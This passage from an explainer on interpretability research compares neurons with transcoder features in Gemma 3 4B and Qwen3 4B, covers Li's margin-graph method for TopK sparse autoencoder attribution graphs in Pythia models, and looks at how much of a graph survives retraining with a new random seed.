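If neurons are this important, a few of them might be able to replace the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did worse than transcoders both at reproducing MLP outputs and at preserving the model's answers. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. When they kept only the few dozen most active neurons for each token in Gemma 3 4B, the squared error exceeded the total variation in the MLP outputs, so always predicting the average output would have been more accurate.

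They then added a trained correction, a single matrix in each layer that transforms the remaining neurons' output. Because the correction is linear, each neuron still writes in one fixed direction. Across the models they tested, the word probabilities now stayed closer to the original model's than with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence. The reconstruction error remained considerably higher than with transcoders. Further corrections reduced the error but did not improve the KL divergence.

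Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. This is consistent with the GPT-2 experiment in the joint report, where matching the answers more closely barely changed the reconstruction error.

The comparison wasn't quite even, though, because they trained the correction partly to lower the KL divergence but tested the public transcoders without any such tuning. That kind of tuning had helped the transcoders in the GPT-2 experiment. A fair comparison would give both sides the same extra training. The result shows that a few dozen neurons per layer can carry most of what is needed to produce the output, but not whether those neurons do better than a transcoder trained for the same goal.

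At the usual number of active features per token, graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than those built from Google DeepMind's transcoders, so neurons don't do better on every measure of a graph.

### What transcoders add

Transcoders have their clearest advantage over neurons in representing specific word pairs, such as "social security" or "prime factors". Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 pairs and, for each, picked the unit in the first six layers that best distinguished the pair from either word without the other. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated this unit contained the pair. For Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6 per cent of the transcoder features and none of the neurons.

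For Qwen3 4B, the figures were 21.7 per cent for features and 0.6 per cent for neurons. The transcoder that produced these features was trained in a way that encourages features at several levels of detail. An ordinary transcoder reached only 2.6 per cent, so having more features was evidently not enough to reach the higher figure.

Probes alone would not have shown the difference, because even neurons that never had "social security" in the text that activated them most could help distinguish the phrase from near misses, with an average score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. A unit can respond a little more to "social security" than to similar text and still mainly represent something else.

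Neurons are also harder to interpret than transcoder features at moderate activations. When a language model was given only the short texts that activated them most strongly, it could tell two neurons apart about as well as two transcoder features. It did noticeably worse on neurons when the texts covered the full range of activations. For example, translating the Russian word for "red" activates three neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, and each of them also responds to unrelated things. Some transcoder features combine two to four neurons and respond only to red.

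The features in a graph that are easiest to name may therefore not be the ones most likely to recur. A "red" feature explains the prompt more cleanly, but the three neurons are certain to be part of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents such features or the transcoder constructs them.

### When removing one feature changes the others

The set of features in a graph can also change without new training, because an intervention can switch other features on or off. Karl Li of Columbia University studied this in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (November 2026), using sparse autoencoders at neighbouring layers of Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters. The autoencoders use a TopK rule, which keeps only the highest-scoring features active.

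Suppose, as an invented example, that an autoencoder has three features and keeps two. A researcher removes a feature one layer earlier, which shifts the scores slightly:

| Feature | Score before | Score after | Activation before | Activation after | Graph's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0 | 2.9 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 |

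An ordinary graph contains only A and B, because only they were active when it was drawn. It correctly predicts that B's score falls by 0.2, but wrongly predicts that B only weakens a little. B actually disappears and C takes its place. Li measures the error as the length of the difference between the predicted and true changes, divided by the length of the true change. The error here is 0.97, hardly better than the 1 for predicting no change.

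In five public pairs of autoencoders, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. Features that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in activations.

Li's remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every feature's score, including those of inactive features, and then selects the top features again. In the example, this gives the exact answer. On one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, it cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121. Running the model again would give the exact activations, and was also faster for most of the workloads Li timed.

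The margin graph predicted the features better than the ordinary graph did, but it predicted the model's behavior worse. Li inserted the predicted activations into Pythia-70M and measured how much the model's preference for the correct verb form ("is" or "are") changed. The margin graph was off by an average of 0.285 logits and the ordinary graph by 0.146. Predicting no change would have been off by 0.237.

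In the three-feature example, only small shifts in the scores separate the two states, so the model itself may hardly have changed. Yet the autoencoder has replaced 3.1 units of B with 3.1 units of C, which is a large change unless the two write nearly the same vector. In the real autoencoders, the switching features' output typically changed 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the model's own state. The autoencoder's error changes at the same moment and cancels the excess, but a graph keeps the old error. Much of the switching is the autoencoder using different features to describe almost the same state.

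### What carries over to transcoder graphs

Li's graphs connect descriptions of the residual stream at neighbouring layers, whereas Anthropic's graphs for Haiku use a cross-layer transcoder. The models Li studied are also presumably far smaller than Haiku, and the output test covers one task and one pair of layers.

The rule for selecting active features matters most. Some public transcoders for Llama use TopK, so graphs drawn with them probably have the same problem. In a JumpReLU transcoder, each feature has its own threshold, so activating one feature doesn't deactivate another. But a feature that crosses its threshold still jumps from zero to at least that value, and the original graph has no node for it. Li didn't measure how often this happens. On a pair of autoencoders whose features rise smoothly from zero, the ordinary graph's median error was only 0.075.

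The strength of the intervention also matters. Reducing a feature by a tenth changed the selection in about a fifth to a quarter of Li's cases, while multiplying it by four changed the selection in at least 95 per cent. Some of the state-capital swaps changed features by much more than that. After such a large change, the original graph may be a poor list of the features that produce the new answer, even if it predicted that answer.

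### How much of a graph survives a new seed

Li also trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M with six random seeds and tried to rewrite the graph from one seed in the features of another. Pairing each feature with a single counterpart recovered 22 per cent of the graph, measured by squared edge weights. Writing each feature as a combination of a few features from the other seed recovered 57 per cent. Only a fifth of the decoder vectors needed just one counterpart.

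Those figures include connections to features that are inactive on the prompt. For the part of the graph that a reader would see, the combinations recovered 85 per cent when Li kept all the features of the second seed, but 47 per cent when each graph contained only its own active features, as published graphs do. Adding back the tenth of the inactive features that had come closest to being selected recovered 73 per cent of the loss.

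None of these studies graphed the same prompt with two cross-layer transcoders that differed only in random seed, so any forecast about Haiku's graphs is indirect. The nodes most likely to recur under a different seed are strongly active features in later layers that closely match a neuron. Researchers can identify these features from the weights alone, before drawing a graph. Features for word fragments, nodes barely above their threshold and the exact number of nodes in a chain are the least likely to recur.

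Groups of features should be more consistent across runs than individual features. If different runs divide the same region differently, one graph might have two features for Texas and another four, but a researcher could merge either set into the same supernode. The state-capital experiments offer some support, since researchers using several methods found evidence of a representation of the state, though in different models. A supernode's link to the answer is more likely to recur than any particular arrow connecting one of its features to the rest of the graph.

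Agreement between cross-layer transcoders trained with different seeds can't rule out a systematic mistake. If the training loss rewards skipping a step, the transcoders may all skip it, and their graphs will all show a path the model doesn't take.
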